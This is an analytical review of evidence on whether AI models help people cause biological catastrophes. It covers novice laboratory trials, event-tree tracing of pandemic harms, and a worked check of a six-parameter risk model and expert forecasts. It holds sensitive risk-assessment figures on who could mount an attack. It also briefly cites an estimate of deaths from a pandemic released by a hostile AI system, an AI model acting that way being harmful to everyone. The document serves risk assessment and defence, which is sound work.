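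We can't tell from benchmark scores how much 2026 models would help novices in the laboratory. The models in the trial had already beaten experts on several biology benchmarks, yet the novices who used them did not finish more often. Zhang and colleagues tested several of the same models and found a large gain in written answers, so the age of the models doesn't explain why the laboratory result was so much weaker. Higher scores in 2026 might mean that novices would now succeed more often, or only that the models have improved at something that wasn't preventing novices from succeeding.

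Joe Torres, another senior author, told the Hindustan Times that the models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations and also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. This suggests that a lack of practical skill was not the only reason the participants failed. Newer models could give more accurate advice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because specialised systems already make fewer errors and other developers may build tools around the models.

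The trial also has little bearing on teams of trained scientists, who might gain most from help with original design. Righetti regards studies of such teams as essential but much harder to run. Researchers would have to recruit whole teams of experts, decide what counts as success in work that nobody has done before, and supervise it closely. The evidence on wider access is therefore much better than the evidence on greater harm, though neither is good.

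### Whether hands-on skill still protects

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether an experiment is going well. If producing a pathogen depends on it, a novice could fail in the laboratory even if a chatbot answered every written question correctly.

Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this idea and create a false sense of security. They list what makes a technical project succeed, drawing on the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical work to build an explosive and on earlier efforts to write down laboratory procedures for viruses. They argue that a language model can describe each element of the list in words. They also base their claim that models already raise the risk on conversations with three models from 2024, which they found gave accurate guidance.

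Their chemical example shows that someone can acquire difficult practical skills for a violent purpose. It doesn't show how often this happens, because failed attempts rarely become case studies. It also may not apply to biology, since work with living material could go wrong in different ways. The conversations have the same limits as expert red-teaming.

Aidan Peppin and his co-authors reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They reviewed the evidence available in late 2024 on language models and biological tools, and found that the studies were few, often speculative and not always open about their methods. None of the studies comparing language models with the internet had established a statistically significant increase in risk. They also objected that the studies' threat models were incomplete, because researchers had not connected better access to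 information with the later stages of the pathway. They concluded that current models did not pose an immediate risk, and called for studies of the whole pathway.

They were right about the missing connection, and most of the evidence since then lacks it too. Their reassurance is less well supported. Several small studies that find no significant effect don't establish that the effect is negligible, because each may have been too small to detect it, as the OpenAI trial probably was.

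Both sides can cite the laboratory trial. The researchers had expected one of the core tasks to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but it had the most successes, and more than half of the internet group completed it without one. So the need for hands-on skill is a weaker barrier than many people assumed, although the novices didn't need a model to overcome it in this task. On the other hand, only 9 of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, so something still stopped nearly everyone, whether or not they had a model.

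Automation might eventually make manual skill less important. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments and Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory carried out more than 36,000 of them. The project cut the cost of making a test protein by 40% compared with an earlier result. But people chose the problem, set the limits and improved some of the materials. The project shows that a model can direct a lot of laboratory work when experts have prepared everything around it, which is a different situation from a novice working alone.

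A larger trial could settle the part of the dispute about skill by comparing three groups of novices, again on safe substitute tasks. One group would use only the internet, one would use current models, and one would receive written advice that experts had checked for errors. Brent and McKelvey's argument implies that correct instructions in words are enough, so the group with checked advice should finish far more often than the internet group. If it didn't, hands-on skill would be the barrier, and more accurate chatbots would not remove it. If it did, the result for the group with current models would show whether those models are already accurate enough. A poor result in that group would then be reassuring only temporarily, since developers are trying to make models more accurate for everyone.

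The trial would need many participants. If 6% of people succeed with the internet alone, researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%, or about 80 in each to detect a rise to 21%. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but Righetti considers money less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such a study well.

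If the novices clearly succeeded with current models, that would refute the claim that these models don't meaningfully help novices. To meet Peppin and colleagues' demand for evidence about the whole chain, researchers would also need to show that the added skill makes a completed attack more likely even if the other stages stay as difficult.

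## Tracing the effects on society after a release

After a release, the attacker's skill matters much less than how fast the infection spreads and how doctors, employers, governments and ordinary people respond. The steps also no longer follow a single sequence, because an outbreak might end within weeks or reach every continent, and a society might cope well or badly in either case. Engineers draw such situations as an event tree, which starts from one event and splits wherever something may or may not stop the damage.

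Illness and death are first-order effects because they follow directly from the release. A second-order effect is a consequence of a first-order one, such as a shortage of goods when too many workers are ill. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* also defines second-order effects as unintended, but it is simpler to classify effects only by their position in the causal chain, since an attacker may well intend a second-order effect such as panic.

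The paper classes biological misuse as a first-order risk, and its pathway ends with mass injury and death. The US government's 2006 bioterrorism assessment was narrower. According to the National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, its analyses relied entirely on estimated deaths, although the department assessed illness and direct economic effects separately. Deaths are easier to count than distrust or lost schooling, but the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, would seem trivial in a tree that counted only deaths.

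### From a release to a pandemic

The tree first splits according to how far the infection spreads.

| Branch | What has to happen | Past event |
|---|---|---|
| A local outbreak that ends | Few people fall ill, and the infection dies out or health workers stop it | The anthrax letters of 2001 |
| An epidemic | The infection moves through a region faster than health workers can find cases | Ebola in West Africa, 2014–2016 |
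| A pandemic | The infection keeps spreading on several continents at once | COVID-19 |

Only the first of these events was an attack. The other two are evidence about spread and response, not about attackers.

An outbreak grows as long as each infected person infects more than one other on average. If the average is two, one case leads to about 1,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If isolation, protective equipment and ordinary caution prevent 60% of infections, the average falls to 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks. So imperfect measures can be enough, but they have to start early because, until they do, the number of people health workers have to find doubles every round.

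The Ebola epidemic shows how much harm late detection can do. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the World Health Organization (WHO) and the affected countries were slow to recognise the outbreak and respond. More than 28,000 people caught the disease and over 11,000 died, just enough to meet the GovAI report's definition of an epidemic. WHO later blamed weak surveillance, limited resources and poor coordination. Even so, the outbreak never became a pandemic, and neither did SARS. In 2003, health authorities in several countries stopped SARS after about 8,000 known cases, mainly by finding and isolating patients, and without a vaccine.

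With COVID-19, by contrast, governments at first acted separately and shared too little information, which Stauffer and colleagues think contributed to the rapid spread. In a briefing for the UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council, they recommend looking for "circuit-breaker" actions that slow or halt a growing disaster. For the first split in the tree, the circuit breaker is early detection followed by prompt action.

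### Illness, death and strain on hospitals

Estimates of the COVID-19 death toll are about three times higher when based on excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond what earlier trends would predict, than when based on reported deaths. The WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) gives 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023 and 7.0 million reported deaths. Excess deaths peaked in 2021 at 10.4 million, which put total deaths 17.9% above the expected number. WHO attributes that peak to more lethal variants and severe strain on health systems.

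The gap of about 15 million between the two totals contains both first-order and second-order deaths. Some people died of COVID-19 without anyone reporting it, while others died of something else because they couldn't get care. WHO thinks indirect deaths made up much of the gap at first and under-reporting explained most of it later, as testing declined. Entering all 15 million in the tree as deaths from overloaded hospitals would therefore be wrong.

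The excess-death figure comes partly from a model. WHO explains in *Global excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* that it estimates deaths in countries with poor records from relationships it observes in countries with good ones. Its earlier estimate, in *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), ranged from 13.3 to 16.6 million for 2020 and 2021 alone. The uncertainty is therefore in the millions, but COVID-19 meets the definition of a global catastrophe used here even on the lowest figures.

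Vaccines and treatments can make an infection less likely to kill, and protective equipment keeps nurses and doctors at work. Keeping routine care open also saves lives, because a hospital that cancels everything else to treat one disease will lose patients to others. When WHO published its 2022 estimate, its director-general called on countries to invest in health systems that can sustain essential services during a crisis.

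### Absence from work and lost output

People miss work in an epidemic because they are ill, caring for someone or afraid. If too many workers in power supply, water or food distribution are absent, people who never catch the disease could also be harmed. This link could matter more than any other in a very severe pandemic, but COVID-19 provides little evidence about it because those services kept running almost everywhere. Protective equipment, spare staff and plans for operating with fewer people could all help keep these services running.

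The evidence on total output is much better. *Pandemic divergence* (Levy Yeyati and Filippini, 2021) cites International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures showing that world output shrank by 3.5% in 2020, which left it about 7% below the IMF's pre-pandemic forecast. Businesses that hardly depended on personal contact suffered too. An IMF (2021) analysis found that most spillovers between industries passed from suppliers to their business customers within the same country, and that spillovers from abroad played a limited role.

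The pandemic's cost over several years is harder to estimate. In January 2021 the IMF put the loss at more than $22 trillion between 2020 and 2025, according to DW's *Pandemic to sink global GDP by $22 trillion* (2021). A year later, Gopinath (2022), in the IMF post *A Disrupted Global Recovery*, expected a loss of close to $13.8 trillion through 2024, relative to pre-pandemic forecasts. But in 2024 the head of the IMF put the loss since 2020 at around $3.3 trillion (Fortune, 2024).

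These figures can't all measure the same thing. The last one is roughly 3% of a year's world output, so it may be the gap remaining in a single year, while the others are totals for several years. It may also include other causes. In an earlier speech that AP reported, the IMF's head attributed a similar sum, $3.7 trillion, to "successive shocks" since 2020, after mentioning the war in Ukraine and rising interest rates as well as the pandemic. Anyone who uses COVID-19 for scale should give the $13.8 trillion as a projection from January 2022, with its period and baseline.

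The economic damage could have spread further through the banks. The IMF's *Slow-Healing Scars* (2021) credits unprecedented policy action with largely avoiding financial stress. It expected world output in 2024 to be about 3% below the earlier projection, compared with a medium-term loss of around 8½% after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. The IMF also believed that the 2020 recession could have been three times worse without swift action (Derhally, 2021, *Swift action prevented Covid-induced recession from being three times worse, IMF says*). That figure is only an estimate, because nobody can observe a recession that didn't happen. The circuit breaker was the action by governments and central banks that kept households and companies from running out of money.

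### Why the same shock spreads further in some places

Suppose two cities have the same outbreak, and in each, 400 people need a hospital bed on the worst day. The first city has 500 free beds and can treat everyone. The second has 200, so half the patients go untreated, the hospital cancels operations, and some people with heart attacks arrive to find no space. The hazard is the same, but the second city's vulnerability adds a branch to the tree.

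Stauffer and colleagues make this point about disasters in general, using the same three factors as Liu and colleagues (hazard, exposure and vulnerability). Institutions prepare for events within a certain range of severity, and when an event exceeds that range, the usual ways of coping can fail together. Their survey of disaster experts identified only 10 of 302 listed hazards as able to escalate globally, including deadly pandemics. They attribute global catastrophes to combinations of hazards and vulnerabilities, not to single hazards. The survey records expert opinion, so it is more useful for suggesting links to investigate than for proving that they exist.

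COVID-19 provides harder evidence, because countries with very different institutions faced the same disease. Gopinath reported that 70% of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated by early 2022, compared with 4% in low-income countries. Advanced economies were expected to return to their earlier growth path that year, while several poorer ones faced losses for much longer. About 70 million more people were in extreme poverty in 2021 than earlier trends implied. Schools in low- and middle-income countries closed for 93 more days on average than those in rich countries, which could reduce their pupils' earnings decades later.

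Some places had large economic losses but few infections. The IMF expected 2024 output in the Pacific Islands to be 10% below earlier projections, although many of them had kept the virus out by closing their borders. IMF economists quoted in The National expected more persistent losses in tourism-dependent economies. The tree therefore needs separate entries for a country's exposure to the infection and its exposure to the economic shock.

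### The anthrax letters and the cost of fear

The anthrax attacks in the United States in the autumn of 2001 belong on the smallest branch of the tree. Someone posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and congressional offices. Five people died and 17 others fell ill, some at the targeted offices and some along the route of the mail.

The response to the anthrax letters was enormous by comparison. Laboratories ran more than a million tests on 125,000 samples, according to Government Executive's *After 9/11, anthrax attacks seemed too natural* (2011). Thousands of Capitol Hill workers took antibiotics for weeks, and mail rooms closed around the country. The largest part of the medical bill came from people who sought preventive treatment without evidence of contact with the letters.

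Making buildings safe cost $320 million, according to a Concordia University study described in Security Magazine's *White Powder Threats Continue to Today*. That is $64 million for each death. Teams checked 26 buildings for contamination and cleaned seven.

Much of this cost came from uncertainty. Nobody knew at first how many letters there were or whether more would follow, and natural outbreaks don't raise the question of further attacks in the same way. Officials also had to persuade people that a cleaned building was safe. A different organisation controlled each contaminated site, and the National Research Council's *Reopening Public Facilities After a Biological Attack* (2005) found that their leaders won varying degrees of public confidence. Better cleaning alone would not have solved this problem, but one trusted source of advice might have reduced unnecessary treatment and the time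 that buildings stayed closed.

The letters are a good reason to include fear as a separate cause in the tree, but they are weak evidence that a small attack could destabilise a country, since the United States absorbed these costs without difficulty.

### Political reaction and conflict between states

Political reactions can make the next outbreak less harmful. In 2002, after the 2001 anthrax letters, Congress passed a law to improve preparations for bioterrorism and other health emergencies. But reactions can also weaken a society. Euronews (2022) reported that in January 2022 the head of the IMF expected gaps in vaccination and growing inequality to cause more protests, tensions and insecurity. That was a forecast, so a writer who uses this link still needs evidence that the unrest happened and that the pandemic caused it.

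A government might also respond to an attack with surveillance. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin worries about "mission creep", in which surveillance that was necessary to stop dangerous actors ends up serving a totalitarian state. Martin considers that outcome implausible and a modest increase in authoritarianism more likely, though both judgments rest on intuition. Time limits on emergency powers, and courts that can end them, would help prevent this mission creep.

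The last link, to conflict between states, has the least support. Stauffer and colleagues suggest that an engineered pandemic might cause more geopolitical tension than a natural one. This is plausible because a government that suspects an attack will look for a culprit, and may blame another state for something a small group did. During COVID-19, American and Chinese officials accused each other over the origin of the virus, and relations worsened, but the two countries did not go to war. A trace that ends in war should therefore include a reason to expect a different outcome. Evidence about the origin that both governments accept, and a direct line of communication between them, could keep the dispute from leading to war.

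### Isolating the AI system's share

None of the harms above is evidence about AI, since neither COVID-19 nor the letters involved a frontier model. To find the model's share of a future catastrophe, an analyst has to compare two trees, one for a world with the model and one for an otherwise similar world without it. Let r be the expected number of releases in a year, and H the average harm that follows each one. With the subscript 1 for the world with the model and 0 for the world without it:

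AI's effect = r₁H₁ − r₀H₀ = (r₁ − r₀)H₀ + r₁(H₁ − H₀)

The first term is the harm from additional releases. If a model only helps novices with laboratory skills, its whole effect is in this term, because the tree after a release stays the same. The second term is the harm added or prevented by changes in what happens after each release. It is positive if AI makes attacks worse or responses weaker, and negative if AI helps people detect outbreaks and develop treatments sooner.

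Analysts disagree about both terms. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) rates how AI might affect expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. It notes that Brent and McKelvey's work points to greater biological risk than earlier studies found, and that if those findings hold, the severity of attacks in particular may be higher than it assessed. It adds that the early RAND trial used different methods and measured a different outcome, so the trial contradicts Brent and McKelvey's work less directly than it seems to.

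As with uplift, the analyst has to say whether the comparison removes one model or all AI. If it removes all AI, defenders lose it as well as attackers. Removing AI from the attacker but not from the health service will exaggerate the risk, and the opposite mistake will understate it.

Defensive uses of AI can help only at the stages that are slowing the response. At the end of December 2019, software from the Canadian company BlueDot picked up reports of unusual pneumonia in Wuhan, and the company warned its clients. People who follow outbreaks without such software noticed at about the same time, and many governments then took weeks to act. Faster detection would have helped little unless those governments had also acted faster.

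Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genome. Trials and manufacturing took most of the following year, and distribution to poor countries took longer still. Using AI to shorten the design stage would have saved almost no time, but using it to shorten trials or improve manufacturing could have saved many lives. For a disease that is harder to design a vaccine against, the design stage might matter most.

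Defensive AI also helps against natural outbreaks, but the formula leaves out this benefit because it counts only deliberate releases. However, Stauffer and colleagues warn that automated decision-making could fail to identify a new pandemic, and that AI could spread false information. Either could weaken the response to any outbreak, deliberate or not.

### A worked trace

Suppose a frontier model helps a small group release a pathogen that can spread between people. In this table, confidence means confidence that the outcome would follow if the cause were present and nothing in the fourth column stopped it.

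| Outcome | Cause | Evidence | What would stop it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outbreak becomes an epidemic | Health workers find cases too late | Ebola, 2014–2016 | Early detection, isolation, protective equipment | High |
| The epidemic becomes a pandemic | Travellers carry the infection faster than governments respond | COVID-19 did this; SARS and Ebola did not | Shared warnings, coordinated measures | Medium |
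| Millions die of the disease | It reaches large populations before vaccines do | 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths | Vaccines, treatment, fewer contacts | Medium, as it depends on the disease |
| Others die for lack of care | Hospitals fill up | Part of the gap between reported and excess deaths in WHO's figures | Spare capacity, routine care kept open | High that it happens, low on the number |
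| Essential services falter | Too many workers are absent | Very little; these services held up during COVID-19 | Spare staff, protective equipment, plans for reduced staffing | Low |
| Output falls sharply | Illness, caution, closures and missing supplies | World output about 7% below forecast in 2020 | Income support, credit for companies | High |
| People lose trust in the authorities | Conflicting advice, unequal access to help | Uneven public confidence after the letters | Consistent advice, fair distribution | Medium |
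| States come into conflict | One government blames another | Accusations over COVID-19, but no war | A joint investigation, direct communication | Low |

The order of the rows does not mean that each causes the next. Output can fall before hospitals fill up, because people become cautious early. Distrust can arise at any point, and it makes the first three outcomes more likely because fewer people then follow advice or accept a vaccine.

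The analyst finds the AI system's contribution by filling in the table again for a world without the system and marking every cell that changes. If the system only taught the group laboratory skills, no cell changes.

### Where such traces fail

A single past plague is a poor basis for estimating the harm from a future pandemic. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates the cost of an engineered pandemic released by a hostile AI system. It assumes a fatality rate like that of the Black Death, which killed 30% to 60% of Europe's population, and assigns a cost of $50,000 to each death. The total is $100 trillion to $140 trillion, which implies 2 to 2.8 billion deaths. Medieval Europe had no vaccines or modern hospitals, but it also depended much less on distant suppliers, so an estimate based on the Black Death could be too high or too low.

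The fixed price per death is a separate problem, because it assumes that social costs rise in proportion to deaths. At that price, COVID-19 would have cost about $1.1 trillion, one-twelfth of the IMF's $13.8 trillion projection, and the anthrax letters would have cost $250,000, less than a thousandth of the clean-up bill. The estimate for the imagined plague may also be too low. If output fell in proportion to the number of workers, losing a quarter of them would cost the world more than $120 trillion within about five years.

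COVID-19 is a limited template despite its very good data. Its 22.1 million excess deaths were only about 0.3% of the world's population, while Stauffer and colleagues reserve "global catastrophic risk" for events that could kill at least 10%, more than 30 times as many. The fact that hospitals, food supply and public order held at 0.3% doesn't show whether they would hold at 10%. It is safer to use several past events and keep only the links that appear in more than one. For example, the 1918 influenza killed many young adults, while COVID-19 killed mostly older people, so the two give very different estimates of how much work a pandemic would disrupt.

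Traces also fail when they leave out changes in people's behavior. During COVID-19, many people began to stay at home before their governments told them to. Such caution slows the infection but also closes restaurants, so it can reduce deaths while increasing economic losses. Projecting the early growth of an outbreak forward will overestimate deaths, but treating the caution as permanent will underestimate them, because people get tired of it.

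The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* found event trees insufficient on their own for modelling terrorism. A tree assigns fixed probabilities to each branch, but a terrorist chooses what to do next. The public and the government also make choices after a release. One remedy is to work through the tree twice, once for a country that trusts its health authorities and once for a country that doesn't. Where the outcomes differ, the analyst should look for evidence about trust before trying to refine the estimated death toll.

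## Putting numbers on the pathway

To estimate deaths from a test result, an analyst has to put a value on every step of the pathway, including the steps nobody has tested. Righetti's GovAI report does this for one scenario, in which one person acting alone deliberately starts an epidemic. Readers can check his model with a calculator, which helps them separate the numbers that deserve some trust from those that are close to guesses.

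### Six parameters

The model multiplies six numbers:

Expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

The first four differ between types of people, so Righetti works them out for three groups and adds the results. The groups are biologists with a doctorate and laboratory experience, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and others. These are his central values for a world without further AI help:

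| Symbol | Meaning | Biologists | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | People in the group who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L | Share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| O | Share of those whom neither practical obstacles nor the police would stop | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R | Share who would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
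| E | Chance that a release kills more than 10,000 people | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D | Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The report defines the third parameter, O, inconsistently. Its summary table labels O as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but the body defines it as the share who succeed outside ideal laboratory conditions. The calculation only works with the body's definition. If the table's label were right, biologists would be worse than untrained people at avoiding detection, and about 306,000 people would be able to carry out an attack, compared with the 89,000 that Righetti reports. The value of O for the two less-trained groups also varies, with 33% in one table and 26% in others, while the text mentions 50%.

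O is also a conditional probability. Someone who has already succeeded at difficult laboratory work is probably more capable and persistent than average, so they should have a better chance of handling the remaining obstacles. Righetti used judgement to adjust O upwards for this instead of adding a formal correlation to the model.

L depends heavily on how long people keep trying. He assumes that of those who work for one month, about a third would continue for three months and one in twelve for a year. Together with survey answers about success rates, this implies that people who persist for at least a year account for 63% of the science graduates who would succeed today. A modest speed-up therefore wouldn't change L much. To raise L a lot, an AI system would have to get novices through the work in the three to six months before most of them give up.

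The evidence for the other parameters is uneven. A comes from statistics on degrees and wealth, and D from records of natural epidemics, some going back to 1600. E is based largely on private conversations with experts, and the report leaves out most of the reasoning because publishing it could help an attacker. That is a good reason, but the omission means outsiders can't check the 20% estimate.

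### The effect of crossing two thresholds

Righetti then asks what would change if AI systems crossed two capability thresholds and nobody added safeguards. They would cross the first if a randomised trial found that AI raises the share of science graduates who can complete the laboratory work within three months from 1% to 11%. (The 2025 laboratory trial is evidence against the models of the time producing a rise that large.) They would cross the second if a panel of judges rated the operational plans that graduates write with AI help as satisfactory.

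In the model, L rises from 20% to 40% for biologists, from 1% to 11% for science graduates and from 0.1% to 1% for others. R doubles for the two less-trained groups, on the assumption that more people try something when they expect it to work. O doesn't change, although one of the thresholds concerns operational planning. He reasons that AI help with planning would be roughly cancelled out because the people who newly pass the laboratory stage would be less able than those who pass it today.

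The table gives his results, with 90% intervals in brackets, beside the products of the rounded entries above.

| | Reported, baseline | By hand | Reported, thresholds crossed | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 124,000 | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) | 1.13 million |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02%–1.4%) | 0.16% | 1.05% (0.15%–12.75%) | 1.14% |
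| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 4,100 | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 28,000 |

The number of able people grows eleven-fold, but the chance of an epidemic grows only seven-fold because the added people belong to groups that are less likely to try. The 150,000 biologists account for about three quarters of the baseline risk, but only a fifth of the risk once the thresholds are crossed, when science graduates account for 60%.

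Righetti values the additional 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion, which he thinks meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If AI also helped attackers discover new pathogens, his estimate would rise to about 50,000 deaths a year. Most of that increase comes from deadlier epidemics, since the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only to 1.3%.

All of these figures assume that AI systems cross the thresholds and that companies and governments do nothing in response. The model doesn't estimate the probability of either, so it is a mistake to quote 1% a year as the present risk from AI.

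### Why the products don't match

The baseline multiplication for biologists goes like this:

150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 = 20,100 people able to do it

20,100 × 0.3 per million ≈ 0.0060 capable attempts a year

Science graduates add about 0.0016 and others about 0.0005, bringing the total to 0.0081. Multiplying this by E gives 0.16% a year, and multiplying that by D gives about 4,100 deaths, twice the reported figure.

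Righetti gave each parameter a range instead of a single number. He had a computer draw a value from each range and multiply them, and repeated this 100,000 times. His headline figures are the medians of those runs. Most of the ranges have a long tail of high values, so a range's median and average can be far apart.

D is the clearest example. Its 90% range is 100,000 to 10 million deaths. He used a lognormal distribution, which is skewed, so the median is about 1 million and the mean about 2.7 million. The 2.5 million in the table is close to the mean, but a typical run of the simulation used a value nearer 1 million, so the product comes out too high. Some of the other entries are nearer to medians, and rounding adds further discrepancies. Part of the gap in the number of able people arises because L for the third group is 0.05% elsewhere in the report instead of 0.1%, which lowers the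 product from 124,000 to 98,000.

"Expected deaths" normally means an average, but the reported 2,000 is a middle value. A lognormal curve fitted to the interval of 146 to 35,000 has an average of roughly 9,000. With the thresholds crossed, the same method gives an average of roughly 80,000, compared with the reported 14,000. A government comparing this risk with others by average harm should use something closer to these rough averages. Most of the average comes from a small chance of a very deadly epidemic, which barely affects the middle value.

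### The parameters that matter most

The estimate is a product, so doubling any one parameter for every group doubles the result, but some parameters could plausibly be further from their central values than others. The next table shows how the hand-calculated 0.16% changes when one parameter at a time moves to either end of Righetti's 90% range for all groups and the others stay at their baseline values.

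| Parameter | Yearly chance, low end | Yearly chance, high end | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, number of people | 0.05% | 0.40% | 8 |
| L, laboratory success | 0.03% | 0.45% | 13 |
| O, operational success | 0.09% | 0.29% | 3 |
| R, share who would try | 0.02% | 1.8% | 100 |
| E, chance of an epidemic | 0.08% | 0.32% | 4 |

D doesn't affect the chance of an epidemic, but varying it across its range changes the expected deaths from about 160 to 16,000 a year, also a factor of 100. Researchers have centuries of data on how many people epidemics kill, but very little on how many people would try to start one.

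Changing one parameter at a time also hides how they combine. In Righetti's simulations, if only the laboratory success rate of science graduates rises, to 10%, the estimate stays below 10,000 deaths a year. If only the share of them who would try rises, to one per million, it stays below 33,000. If both rise to those levels, it exceeds 100,000.

The ratio between the two yearly chances is less sensitive to this uncertainty than either percentage. If R is ten times too high for every group, both chances fall tenfold, and the second is still seven times the first. But if only the biologists' R were ten times higher, they would account for most of the risk in both worlds, and the ratio would fall below three.

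### How many people would try

Righetti defines trying as putting at least a month of work into a virus weapon. Case studies of past plots suggested about two comparable science graduates in 30 years, or around 0.01 per million a year. A comparison with plots to assassinate American presidents suggested about 0.1 per million. He also used a survey by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, in which answers for science graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million, though he thought some respondents had misread the question. He used his judgement to weight these sources and reached a final estimate of 0.03 per million, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3.

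Past cases are a poor guide partly because failed and abandoned plots often never become public. For one well-known poison, public records show about eight American incidents this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually had such intentions, over 30 times the rate of recorded incidents. Terrorism also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and an average over several decades would have been wrong for most of those decades.

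His entries can be roughly checked against recorded cases. If people who could never succeed are as likely to try as those who could, the three groups together make about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, nearly all of them hopeless. He counts 13 people in one database who pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024, or about 0.4 a year, and many of them weren't seeking anything that could cause an epidemic. The estimate therefore depends on most attempts leaving no public trace. That could be right, but if it isn't, the baseline is several times too high.

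It is also uncertain whether people who want to kill would switch weapons. Transformer describes the average American mass shooter as a man in his mid-30s without particular expertise or resources, and asks whether he would use a bioweapon instead of bullets if he had the chance. The threshold scenario doubles R as a guess at the answer for people in general. Without the doubling, the hand-calculated chance would be 0.69% instead of 1.14%, so about two fifths of the risk in that scenario depends on an assumption about motivation that no laboratory trial could test. Intelligence agencies may have better evidence, but they are unlikely to publish it.

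### What eleven reviewers thought

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed an earlier draft and gave their own estimates. Righetti chose experts whose published views differed, advised everyone to spend about five hours on the task, and let them depart from the model in their final answers.

Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) when AI systems crossed the two thresholds. Their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. These figures are close to Righetti's but somewhat lower. (The web summary of his report also gives 0.1% and 0.6%, so readers may see either pair.) The experts alone expected the number of able people to grow about fivefold, from 75,000 to 350,000, while Righetti expected elevenfold growth.

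The agreement is weaker support than it looks. The reviewers had read his reasoning and seen his numbers first, which tends to pull estimates towards them. They also disagreed much more than the medians suggest. In several cases, two reviewers gave 90% ranges for the same parameter that didn't overlap. Their uncertainty grew along the pathway, with the typical range covering a factor of about ten for the number of people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for the deaths. The review is good evidence that informed people find the model reasonable, but it can't show that the model is accurate.

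### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Williams and colleagues asked about the overall risk more directly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran their survey, 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then revised their estimates for 13 scenarios in which language models had reached some new capability.

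The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year as a baseline, and at 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of specialists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the written benchmark on laboratory problems. The generalists gave similar answers. The survey covers any human-caused epidemic, so its baseline should be higher than the 0.15% for lone wolves. The different death tolls hardly affect the comparison, because Righetti gives a 95% chance that an epidemic in his scenario would kill more than 100,000.

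In both sources' estimates, AI multiplies the risk by between five and seven, but the estimates aren't independent. Righetti co-wrote the survey and used its answers to set his parameters, and the institute chose his five superforecasters from the survey's respondents.

The survey also shows how hard it is to forecast from a benchmark. Most respondents expected AI to match the top team only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, a few months after they answered. Taken literally, the condition for the 1.5% estimate now holds. But respondents who thought this result was years away may have been imagining a system that was also much more capable than o3 in other ways.

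The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living virus, and at 1.5% if AI scored well on a written test, even though the first condition is surely more alarming. The difference may be noise, or the experts may have treated the test as a sign of much wider abilities, but a quarter of a percentage point is too small to be worth interpreting.

The same experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% with stronger protection against misuse of the models and mandatory checks on orders of sensitive materials.

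The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed forecasters again after the 2025 laboratory trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most respondents slightly lowered their forecasts for 2028. They also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that AI multiplied novices' success by five. In Righetti's model, multiplying L by five for science graduates and others, with everything else at its baseline value, has almost the same effect, raising the yearly chance by a factor of 2.0. The risk rises by much less than a factor of five because biologists, whose L is unchanged, account for most of the baseline risk.

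The forecasts also moved closer together after respondents saw the trial results and one another's answers. Some of this convergence probably reflects learning from the evidence, but some may reflect deference to the group, and a narrower range is an improvement only if it still contains the true value.

### From a benchmark score to a probability

Most developers have benchmark scores rather than trial results, so it would help to know how a score should change a parameter such as L. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tries to work this out for a single step in a cyberattack, a criminal group's creation and use of malware. The method could be applied to biology, but it would need new estimates.

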